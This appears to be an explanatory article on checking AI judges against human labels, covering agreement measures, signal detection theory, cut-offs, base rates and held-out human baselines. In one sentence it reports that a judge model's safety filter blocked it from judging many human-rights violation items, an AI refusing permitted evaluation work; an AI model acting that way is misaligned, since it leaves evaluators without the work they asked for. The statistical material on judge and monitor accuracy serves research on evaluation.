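# Evaluating AI evaluators: where and at which thresholds their verdicts diverge from human labels

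## What evaluator agents are and how they are checked against people

An evaluator agent is an AI model, with or without tools, that scores or labels the output or actions of another AI system. It is usually called a "judge", and much of the literature uses the term "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Companies and research groups use judges to rank models, filter training data, assign rewards during training and decide whether an agent completed a user's task.

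In all of these uses, the judge replaces a human reader. The standard way to test a judge is therefore to check how closely its verdicts match human labels on the same items, which researchers call meta-evaluation. The result also depends on the measure of agreement, the score needed to pass, and mistakes in the human labels.

### What a judge does

The simplest judge receives one answer together with a rubric, a written set of criteria that spells out what earns which score, and returns a number or a verdict. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as

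ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the item under evaluation, C is whatever comes with it (the rubric, perhaps a reference answer or some examples) and ŷ is the verdict. A single score is not the only format. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, describes two common alternatives: the judge picks the better of two answers, or it works through a checklist of small questions.

In every format, the judge has only x and C. That is usually enough for a summary or a chat reply, but not when an agent reports that it has saved a file and the judge cannot open the folder, or when a medical answer quotes a dose that the judge's model never learned. An agent judge can check such claims by opening the folder or looking up the dose. You et al. describe it as picking a check, carrying it out, adding the result to its findings, and repeating until it gives a verdict. Their definition excludes asking the same model for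 five overall scores and taking a vote, because none of the five runs checks anything in particular.

Much of an agent judge's work is evaluating trajectories, the full records of an agent's steps on a task, which can be very long. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) collected computer-use recordings with a median of 121 steps. In one 115-step example, the agent was asked for a logo with a triangle but used a pentagon. It then recoloured and exported the logo as requested, so the ending looks like success. A direct judge gets all the screenshots in a single request and has to spot the pentagon among them, while an agentic judge can search the log and open the frames it needs. In the study's tests, tools helped some models and made others worse.

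### Why people stopped labelling everything

A human label is the verdict of one rater or the pooled verdict of several on an item, and those raters together form the rater panel. Human labels are still the reference, but they take a lot of time to produce. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three experts check the work of three coding agents on 55 software tasks. The experts spent an estimated 58 hours judging separately and another 28.5 hours debating to reach a consensus. Before the debate, any two of them disagreed roughly 10 to 30% of the time. An agent judge did the same job for about 2% of the time and money.

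Longer tasks take people more time to judge. Reviewers for AgentHorizon needed 212.5 hours to check 850 items, an average of fifteen minutes per yes-or-no answer. The labelling task in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) requires a verdict at every step, over hundreds of steps and dozens of subgoals. Training runs need verdicts continuously, and no panel of people can supply them that fast.

Substitutes for human judges go back to machine translation. In 2002, *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues) proposed a formula that scores a translation by its overlap with human reference translations. It was offered as an "automated understudy" for human judges, whose evaluations could take months. Such formulas need a reference text and work poorly on open-ended answers. Model judges took over after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which reported that strong LLMs agreed with people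 over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Agent judges followed in October 2024. The one built by Zhuge and colleagues matched their experts' consensus about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for a plain LLM judge. The models tested in these studies are long out of date, but researchers still check judges in much the same way.

### A meta-evaluation, step by step

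In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges against human labels. They sampled 400 trivia questions and put them to nine language models. Three people marked 1,200 of the answers as correct or incorrect, and the majority vote became the label. Each person matched that vote about 98.5% of the time, so the researchers had only one person label each of the remaining answers. They then ran thirteen judges on the same answers. Two were plain text-matching rules. The other eleven received prompts based on the guidelines the people had used, with instructions to reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Finally, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the human labels to decide what the judges could be used for.

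Most material needs more careful labelling than trivia does. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students reviewed each of 931 phone-agent runs. Pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled the disputed runs by discussion. Lù and colleagues created their failures deliberately. People recorded two closely related tasks, and the researchers then swapped the instructions, so each recording shows the wrong task done competently. This choice of samples limits what anyone can conclude, because a judge's results on such near-misses are weak evidence of how it would do on agents that simply get stuck.

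Whether a judge can stand in for people depends on the use. In Thakur and colleagues' data, judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could still give a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one. Nobody should publish such a score as if a person had given it. A crude rule was enough to pick the better model, though. It only checked whether the reply contained the reference answer, yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did.

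### Measures of agreement

Studies report agreement in many ways; *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists nine measures in common use in medicine alone. A small invented example is enough to show how the main ones work. A rater panel and a judge have both scored the same 100 answers as 1 (poor), 2 (fair) or 3 (good):

| | Judge: 1 | Judge: 2 | Judge: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel: 1** | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
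| **Panel: 2** | 12 | 26 | 2 | 40 |
| **Panel: 3** | 2 | 14 | 24 | 40 |
| **Total** | 32 | 42 | 26 | 100 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of items that both sides scored the same, which is the diagonal of the table: pₒ = (18 + 26 + 24) / 100 = 0.68. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Two raters who both give mostly 3s will often agree even if neither reads the items.

*Cohen's kappa* takes the luck out:

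κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same overall mix of scores at random. Multiplying the matching totals and adding the products gives 0.20 × 0.32 + 0.40 × 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.26 = 0.336, so κ = 0.344 / 0.664 = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The size of the correction for chance agreement varies. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a labelled winner. Qwen 3 8B agreed with the labels 83% of the time and had a kappa of 0.62, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.90. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, they report a much larger gap of 34 to 41 points between percent agreement and kappa. That figure calls for caution because their percent agreement excludes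 items that people called a tie, while the one-third chance rate they use to explain the gap assumes ties are included. With that chance rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report.

Kappa treats one-point and two-point misses the same. It can also fall sharply when one label is very common, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa.

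*Quadratic-weighted kappa* counts each miss by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

In the table, 30 answers miss by one point and 2 miss by two, so the observed value is (30 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 100 = 0.38. Assigning scores at random would give 1.204, so κ_w is 0.68. This is higher than 0.52 because nearly all the misses are small. On a ten-point scale, a judge can be one point off on most answers and still do very well on this measure, which is a problem if the pass mark falls between the judge's score and the human's.

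*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same shape,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

with Dₒ the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike kappa it takes any number of raters and tolerates missing labels, and the researcher chooses how to count the size of a miss. With squared differences the table gives 0.68; with a plain match-or-miss count it gives 0.51. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, treats the match-or-miss version as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when there are two raters. It is very close (0.514 against 0.518) but not the same, because alpha pools both raters' scores before working out chance. Scott's pi, which Thakur and colleagues prefer to kappa, pools them too. Alpha yields one number for the whole group, so a low value leaves open whether the judge or the people caused it. On MT-Bench the people alone are enough to produce one: *Rating Roulette* (2025) found raw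 agreement of 0.827 between human raters there, and an alpha of only 0.478.

*Rank correlation* measures whether judge and panel put the items in the same order. Spearman's version is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks,

ρ = cov(r_panel, r_judge) / (σ_panel · σ_judge)

where r stands for the ranks and σ for their standard deviations. It gives 0.73 here. Kendall's tau works on pairs: in its basic form, the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, over all pairs. Take one point off every score the judge gives and neither figure changes at all. A judge could have a perfect correlation with people and still be far too harsh, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) adds Cohen's kappa as a second step for this reason.

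*Precision* and *recall* need a yes-or-no verdict. Say that a 3 is a pass and everything else a fail. The panel passes 40 answers, the judge passes 26, and they share 24. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 24 / 26 = 0.92

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 24 / 40 = 0.60

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the human labels confirm. Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of the panel's passes that the judge also passed. Neither formula includes the 58 answers that both the judge and the panel failed. The false positive rate does include them, because it is the share of the panel's 60 fails that the judge passed (2 / 60 = 0.03). Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are positive according to the human labels (40% here). Both precision and recall depend on which verdict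 counts as "positive", which is a finished task for a phone agent and may be a violation for a safety monitor.

No single metric covers all of this. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) suggests combining metrics, such as kappa with precision and recall for each class. Even together, these metrics still measure the judge against human labels. James stresses that agreement shows consistency, not correctness. If the panel misread the guidelines, a judge that makes the same mistake gets a perfect score.

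### Random and systematic error

Two judges can both be one point away from the panel's score on every answer and still differ in how close their averages are to the panel's. An erratic judge scores a point too high or too low as if by coin toss, so its average will typically land within about 0.1 of the panel's over 100 answers and within about 0.01 over 10,000. A strict judge always scores a point too low, so its average stays exactly one point low however many answers it scores. The strict judge's error is systematic, meaning that it goes in the same direction on items of the same kind and therefore does not average out.

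The judge in the table has some of both. Its average score is 1.94 and the panel's is 2.20, an offset of −0.26, and 28 of its 32 misses are too low. Most of the measures would not show that the judge is harsh rather than lenient. Swapping the rows and columns turns it into an equally lenient judge but leaves percent agreement, both kappas, alpha and rank correlation unchanged. Only the yes-or-no measures change. Precision and recall trade values, and the false positive rate rises from 0.03 to 0.22 (16 / 74).

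Running the judge again does not help either, because a consistent judge can still be biased. When Norman and colleagues gave their 21 judges the same pairs several times, Qwen 3 8B returned nearly identical verdicts, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, yet it had the strongest position bias of the group. Every pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the answer in the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from that half.

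Leniency is another systematic error. Thakur and colleagues modelled each judge as giving the right verdict with some probability and otherwise answering "correct" with probability P₊, which would be 0.5 for an unbiased judge. They estimated P₊ at 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B. This leniency can fairly be attributed to the judge on trivia questions with near-unanimous human labels. When human labels agree less, a gap shows only that the judge and the human panel differ, and the panel may be the one that is too strict or too lenient.

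### Three kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" has three meanings in this field. The most familiar is the cut-off, the score at which a graded judgement becomes a yes-or-no verdict. In the table, lowering the judge's pass mark to 2 while keeping the panel's at 3 raises the judge's recall from 0.60 to 0.95 and reduces its precision from 0.92 to 0.56, even though the judge's scores stay the same.

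Another threshold concerns the comparison of two systems: how large must the gap between their average scores be before a judge can order them as people would? Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, worked this out for translation metrics, with

pairwise accuracy = (system pairs that metric and people order the same way) / (all system pairs)

They sorted 6,530 pairs of translation systems by the size of the score gap and computed the accuracy at each size. A gap of 1.39 BLEU points corresponded to 70% accuracy and a gap of 2.34 to 80%, but no BLEU gap was large enough for 90%. CometKiwi, a trained neural metric with a different scale, reached 90% at a gap of 0.85 points. Accuracy also depended on which systems were compared. For a gap of two BLEU points, it was about 90% between versions of one system and about 55% between unrelated systems.

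Accuracy against a majority label cannot alone determine whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, because individual people do not match the majority perfectly either. One natural standard is the held-out human baseline, which is how well one rater agrees with the pooled label of the others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns a similar idea into a statistical procedure that leaves out each rater in turn and tests whether the judge can take that rater's place.

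*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to datasets in which different people labelled different items. The test draws a few human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's and recomputes Krippendorff's alpha. With a panel of three labels, a judge passes by default if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that the swap raises disagreement (1 − α) by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough for the test. With a standard step-by-step prompt, 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset passed. When each judge used the best of five prompts, 95 passed, though some of that increase may be due to chance from having five tries. Passing depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passes on one dataset has to be tested again on the next.

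## How a threshold changes agreement in theory

A judge's verdict on an item depends on how much evidence the judge finds and how much it requires before it flags anything. Both affect agreement with human labels. A single agreement figure combines their effects, but signal detection theory measures them separately. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in lie detection, jury decisions, medical diagnosis and factory inspection. Like judging whether answers are harmful, these tasks involve sorting cases into two kinds on imperfect evidence.

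### Evidence and cut-off

In the model, the judge sees an amount of evidence of harm, x, for each answer and flags the answer if x is above a cut-off. Because the evidence is noisy, some harmless answers look harmful and some harmful ones look fine, so no cut-off separates the two groups completely. The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the shares of harmful and harmless answers, respectively, that the judge flags.

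Suppose that a judge's evidence of harm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for harmless answers and 2 for harmful ones. With a cut-off of 1, the judge flags 84% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones. With a cut-off of 2, it flags 50% of the harmful answers and 2% of the harmless ones. The judge can tell the two groups apart equally well in both cases, but the higher cut-off requires more evidence to flag an answer.

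Two formulas express this:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.84) is 1, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.16) is −1 and z(0.023) is −2. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two means in units of their spread. The *criterion*, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the means. At a cut-off of 1, d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. At a cut-off of 2, d′ = 0 − (−2) = 2 again, but c = 1. A positive c means that the judge tends not to flag, which makes it lenient if a flag marks harm and strict if a flag marks success.

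The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves from high to low. In the example it starts at (0, 0), passes through (0.02, 0.50) and (0.16, 0.84), and ends at (1, 1). Every point on it has a d′ of 2. A more discerning judge has a curve closer to the top left corner. The area under the curve, 0.92 here, is the chance that a random positive gives more evidence than a random negative. A judge that scores on a ten-point scale gives nine points of the curve in one run, because each step between neighbouring scores can serve as a cut-off.

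Two models can be equally accurate even when one has a much higher threshold for answering yes. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that had to decide whether to call a tool. Two of them, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracies on each class) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

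### The better cut-off depends on the base rate

Assume for now that the human labels are correct. The counts below are for 1,000 answers, rounded to whole answers:

| Base rate | Cut-off | True positives | Misses | False positives | True negatives | Precision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 757 | 0.37 | 84% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 2 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 880 | 0.71 | 93% | 0.55 |
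| 50% | 1 | 421 | 79 | 79 | 421 | 0.84 | 84% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 2 | 250 | 250 | 11 | 489 | 0.96 | 74% | 0.48 |

Kappa is higher with a cut-off of 2 when 10% of the answers are harmful, but higher with a cut-off of 1 when half are, even though the judge behaves the same way in both cases. When 10% are harmful, raising the cut-off from 1 to 2 loses 34 true positives but avoids about 120 false positives. When half are harmful, it loses 171 true positives and avoids only 68 false positives.

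The cut-off that gives the most raw agreement is the point where an answer is as likely to be harmful as harmless. With base rate p, that point in the example is

x = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

which is 1.0 for a base rate of 50%, 2.1 for 10% and 3.3 for 1%. Kappa moves in the same direction, though its best cut-off is not quite the same. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, gives a general expression that, for Cohen's kappa, comes to

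κ = 2p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (p + m − 2pm)

where m is the share of items that the judge flags. The two cut-offs in the example tie at a base rate of about 18%.

Comparing kappas from datasets with different base rates is therefore risky. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners gave yes-or-no verdicts on 60 eyes and agreed on 53. Nearly all the shared verdicts were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. Rebalancing the 53 agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this effect as the kappa paradox.

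Precision can mislead in the same way. With a cut-off of 1, 84% of the example judge's flags are right on a test set where half the answers are harmful. If only 10% of the answers in daily use are harmful, just 37% of its flags will be right at the same cut-off.

### Why judges overcount rare behaviours

Often nobody needs the individual verdicts, only the share of answers that are harmful. A judge's count of that share has two parts. Positives make up a share p of the items, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. Negatives make up the rest, and it flags a fraction FPR of those. The measured rate is therefore

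m = FPR × (1 − p) + TPR × p = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

In the example this gives:

| True rate | Measured, cut-off 1 | Measured, cut-off 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 16.5% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 26.1% |

The measured rate of harmful answers can never fall below the judge's false positive rate (FPR), even if the model under test gives no harmful answers. When only 1% of answers are harmful, the judge has 99 chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to miss a harmful answer. False positives and misses cancel when the share of harmful answers is p = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), where TPR is the true positive rate. This share is 50% for a cut-off of 1 and 4.4% for a cut-off of 2. The judge overcounts harmful answers when they are rarer than this and undercounts them when they are more common, so a judge with any false positives will overcount a behaviour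 that is rare enough.

Differences between models also shrink. If one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and another 2%, the judge with a cut-off of 1 reports 16.5% and 17.2%. The twofold difference becomes a relative difference of about 4%, which takes a large sample to detect. Even the ranking of the two models is reliable only if the judge has the same error rates on both, which fails if it is biased toward one model's style.

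Safety limits need the same conversion. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the failure rate measured by the judge. For a true limit of 5% and a cut-off of 1, the converted limit is 19.3%, minus a margin for sampling error. Solving the formula for p gives the true failure rate if the judge's error rates are known well enough.

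The factor TPR − FPR, called *Youden's J*, is the fraction of a true difference between models that remains in the judge's counts. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2 and ranks judges in the same order. In one of their cases, two judges labelled 1,000 items, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other items; Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B had higher plain accuracy, but A had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75) and a higher J (0.61 against 0.49), so A preserves more of the difference between models.

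But much of A's advantage may come from where its cut-off is set. Under the signal-detection model, the counts imply a d′ of about 1.8 for A and 1.6 for B. With only 83 violations, that gap could easily be due to chance. The criteria are further apart, at 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. Lowering B's cut-off might make B about as useful as A.

Choosing a cut-off by Youden's J also implicitly weights misses against false alarms. Smits showed that it treats a miss as (1 − p) / p times as bad as a false alarm, where p is the share of violations. With 8.3% violations, a miss counts 11 times as much. This does no harm when the aim is to compare models, because J determines how much of the difference between them remains. But if the judge blocks answers before users see them, someone ought to choose the ratio deliberately.

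### Same ranking, different verdicts

Suppose a person reads the 1,000 answers in the 10% mix and finds the same evidence in each as the judge does. The person flags every answer with evidence above 1, and the judge flags every answer with evidence above 2. They rank the answers identically but disagree on every answer between 1 and 2, which is about 16% of the total, and kappa is only 0.41. In each disagreement, the person flags the answer and the judge does not, so lowering the judge's cut-off to 1 would remove them all.

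*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measures how a real judge's agreement with correct labels changes with the pass mark. Zhu assembled short science answers from known elements, so the correct labels contained no annotation error, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each answer against a ten-element list. The judge's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals. It accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of those present, so almost all its mistakes were lenient. Its pass-or-fail verdicts were right 96%, 93%, 90% and 92% of the time at pass marks of 4, 5, 6 and 7. The average correct total was 5.45, so the middle pass marks had more answers close to them.

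A judge's scores can be stretched as well as shifted relative to a human's, even when the two rank outputs similarly. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater scored raw decompiler output (source code reconstructed from a finished program) and versions that a language model had tidied up. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.77, but the quality gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores. Nearly all of that difference came from how the two scored the raw output. With one rater and 20 pairs, it is unclear whose scores were more accurate, but if the pass mark had fallen between their scores for raw output, they would have disagreed on much of it.

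A person and an AI judge disagree most often on answers near the cut-off, even if neither is biased. If they use the same cut-off but each reads the answer with independent, normally distributed noise, they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), where q is the chance that a reading falls above the cut-off. For an answer exactly at the cut-off, q is 0.5 and they disagree half the time. They disagree 27% of the time when the answer is one standard deviation of the noise away from the cut-off, and 4% of the time when it is two away. A dataset full of borderline answers will therefore produce low agreement with almost any judge.

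*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) found this pattern when it tested whether models hold their position under attack or give in. Most disagreements between judge and human labels involved partial capitulation, and very few were between fully holding and fully giving in. On 30 items that two people had labelled, kappa for the hold-or-capitulate verdict was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and judge. The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to ambiguous cases, which is plausible, but 30 items are too few to settle it. A shifted cut-off would also put the disagreements near the boundary, but most of them would then be in the same direction.

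### Misplaced cut-off or poor discrimination?

Two judges with the same kappa can need different fixes. On a dataset split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, the example judge with its cut-off at 2 catches 50% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A second judge, with a d′ of only 1.28 and a neutral cut-off, catches 74% and wrongly flags 26%. Both have a kappa of 0.48. Moving the first judge's cut-off to 1 raises its kappa to 0.68. The second judge's cut-off already gives its highest kappa, so improving it requires better evidence, perhaps from a stronger model or from tools.

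Calculating d′ and c from the two error rates helps distinguish a misplaced cut-off from poor discrimination. If the judge gives graded scores, trying every cut-off on labelled items is even better. If another cut-off removes most of the disagreement, the original was misplaced. If every cut-off only trades misses for false alarms, the judge discriminates poorly. The chosen cut-off then needs a test on fresh labels, as Collot and colleagues point out, because the best of several cut-offs will look slightly better than it is on the data used to select it.

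Raw error counts are a poor guide to a judge's cut-off. At a base rate of 10%, the example judge with a neutral cut-off makes nine false positives for every miss, because there are nine times as many negatives. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, reports that the judge Fanar missed violations about fourteen times as often as it wrongly flagged compliant answers, while ChatGPT made more false alarms than misses. The base rate alone can't explain opposite imbalances on the same items, so a difference in cut-offs is likely. The comparison is still imperfect, because Fanar's safety filter blocked it from judging many of the violations.

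A low cut-off and a low d′ can also occur together for a good reason. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, a study of pneumonia diagnoses, estimated that skill explains 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions. Less skilled radiologists set lower cut-offs, which makes sense if missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm. If all radiologists had to use the same cut-off, the less skilled ones would miss more cases. The same caution may apply to raising the cut-off of a judge with a low d′.

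### Where the assumptions fail

The model places all the evidence about an item on one scale with one cut-off, but real judges may apply different cut-offs to different kinds of item. Suppose the example judge uses a cut-off of 0 for long answers and 2 for short ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of each, with the same base rate. The judge catches 98% of harmful long answers and wrongly flags 50% of harmless ones. For short answers, the rates are 50% and 2%. Across the whole dataset, they are 74% and 26%, the same as for the weak judge with a d′ of 1.28, even though this judge's d′ is still 2 within each group. Adjusting the cut-off separately for long and short answers would fix this, but no single adjustment for all answers would.

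Something similar may explain part of the leniency Zhu measured, since five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Rewriting those lines looks more promising than setting a stricter pass mark for everything.

The criterion can also include habits unrelated to the evidence. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "no" meant "use it". Some models' apparent reluctance to act was mostly a bias toward answering "no". Reversing a judge's question is an easy way to check for this bias. The study also casts doubt on the idea that evidence is smoothly graded, because the models' answers depended on whether an action would help but hardly at all on how much.

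**Equal spread.** If harmful answers vary more than harmless ones, d′ changes with the cut-off. Let the spread of the positives in the example be 1.67 instead of 1. The judge's d′ is then 1.6 at a cut-off of 1 and 2.0 at a cut-off of 2, so a more cautious judge looks more perceptive. A corrected measure allows for this:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(TPR) − s × z(FPR)]

where s is the spread of the negatives divided by that of the positives. With s = 0.6, it gives 1.46 at both cut-offs.

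Human judgments often show unequal spread. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) analysed an experiment in which 31 airport screeners were told to flag bags more readily. Their d′ fell, while d_a with s = 0.6 stayed constant. This is probably because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, which is surely true of harmful answers too. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* therefore warns against comparing d′ from single points and recommends looking at whole curves.

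Cacioli (2026) found the same asymmetry in language models in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, but tested it in only one setting. He used the probability that three small models assigned to their own trivia answers as the evidence, and estimated s at between 0.52 and 0.84. His data also show that a diagnosis can depend on the measure used. By d_a, Mistral discriminated better than Llama-3-Instruct (1.97 against 1.39), and he concluded that Mistral needed a different cut-off rather than more ability. But Mistral was worse by the area under the curve (0.71 against 0.77), which doesn't assume normal distributions. When the two measures disagree like this, the area is the safer guide to how well a model ranks its answers.

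Errors in the human labels can make a judge look less accurate than it is. Suppose the rater panel misses one harmful answer in five, at random, and never flags a harmless one. On a dataset where half the answers are harmful, the judge with a cut-off of 1 still appears to catch 84% of the positives. But its apparent false positive rate rises from 16% to 27%, because it flags most of the harmful answers that the panel missed, and these count as false alarms. Its d′ seems to drop from 2.0 to 1.6. At a base rate of 10%, the apparent false positive rate rises only to 17%. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* found that in medical screening, too, the distortion of the false positive rate grew with the base rate, while that of the true positive rate did not.

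Mistakes that the judge shares with the panel instead make the judge look more accurate than it is. Pooling several raters' votes does not remove the problem. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, pooled labels often make judges appear to match or surpass people.

People's cut-offs may also move with the base rate. Sterchi and colleagues cite several baggage-screening experiments in which people were less likely to flag bags, with or without prohibited items, when such items were rare. The calculations above treat true and false positive rates as stable, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises for practical purposes, but this is doubtful for human observers. A judge that scores each answer separately has no information about how rare harm is in the batch, whereas a panel working through hundreds of harmless answers can notice.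 The two could then agree on a balanced test set but disagree in daily use because the panel's cut-off has moved.

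## What re-analysed human ratings show about the labels

If three people score a summary, the median is 3 whether their scores are 3, 3 and 3 or 1, 3 and 5. An AI judge that gives 5 is two points off the label in both cases, but in the second case one of the three raters agreed with it. Most datasets for checking judges contain only a pooled label, usually a majority vote, a mean or a median. A few keep every individual rating, and researchers have re-analysed some of these to find out how much disagreement among raters the pooled labels leave out.

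When a judge's verdict differs from the label, the judge is at fault only if three things hold:

1. The item has one correct verdict.
2. The panel rated the property that the judge is supposed to rate.
3. Pooling cancels the raters' individual mistakes, so that the label is the correct verdict.

Most of the re-analysis so far concerns pooling.

### Grouping items by human disagreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, sorted items by how many of their human labels matched, then measured agreement within each group. One of their datasets was MNLI, in which people read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair of sentences has five human labels. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the values of Krippendorff's alpha were:

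| Human labels | Share of items | People with one another | Judge with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five match | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five match | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer match | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Elangovan and colleagues argue that the judge looks as good as a person over the whole dataset largely because the labels are noisy. If the judge reproduced the majority view, they argue, the gap between it and people would vanish on items where the human raters were unanimous, but the gap remains on those items.

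The sorting rule nearly fixes the human column in advance, but leaves the judge's column free to vary. In a group where four of the five labels match, six of the ten pairs of raters agree on each item. With three about equally common labels, that gives an alpha of 0.4 however good or bad the raters are.

### The held-out human baseline

The comparison is uneven in another way too. The judge faces a pooled label, in which some of the raters' noise has cancelled out, while each person faces another single person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (November 2026) deals with this on three datasets from software engineering:

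| Dataset | Items | Raters per item | Scale | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | 1–5 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | 0–4 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | 1–5 | Mistral Large |

A commit message is the note a programmer attaches to a change. People rated how well each message described what had changed and why. They rated the summaries of Java and Python code for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. Each "original judge" is the judge that the dataset's earlier study reported as its best.

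The pooled label is the median rating. Earlier studies compared judges with people by what the researchers call the *raw gap*:

Δ_raw = α_people − α_judge

Here α_people is the agreement of the raters with one another, and α_judge is the agreement of the judge with the pooled label. The *matched gap* replaces the human term:

Δ_match = α_held-out − α_judge

The new term, α_held-out, is the held-out human baseline. To compute it, the researchers pair each rater's score on an item with the median of the other raters' scores, then calculate a single alpha over all the pairs. In both formulas, a positive gap favours people. The two gaps differ by α_people − α_held-out, entirely because of the change of target.

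On code readability that change reverses the result. The nine raters agreed with one another at only 0.23 and Mistral Large agreed with the label at 0.28, so the raw gap slightly favours the judge. But a held-out rater agreed with the median of the other eight at 0.40, which gives a matched gap of +0.12 in favour of people, although with 124 snippets it is not statistically significant. Ordinary correlations behave in much the same way. If any two raters correlate at r and their errors are independent, one rater correlates with the average of k others at

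r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.23 and k = 8 this is also 0.40.

Over all items, the matched gap favoured people in all nine combinations of dataset, language and criterion. It ranged from 0.03 for how well commit messages explain the reason for a change to 0.30 for the fluency of Java summaries. So when a judge seems to beat people on the raw gap, it is often only because the judge had an easier target.

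### Why disputed items flatter an outsider

In both studies, AI judges appeared to outperform people on the items that people disagreed about most. Matching the target does not fully explain this, because selecting items by disagreement also introduces bias.

Suppose three people each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, independently. Now keep only the items on which the first two disagree. Exactly one of them is right on each of these items, so each is right half the time on average. The third person, who had no part in the selection, is still right 80% of the time and agrees with each of the others half the time on average, while those two never agree with each other. The third therefore looks far better, although all three are equally good. Even a coin toss would agree with each of the first two half the time, and Elangovan and colleagues got a similar result by simulating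 a labeller that guessed at random.

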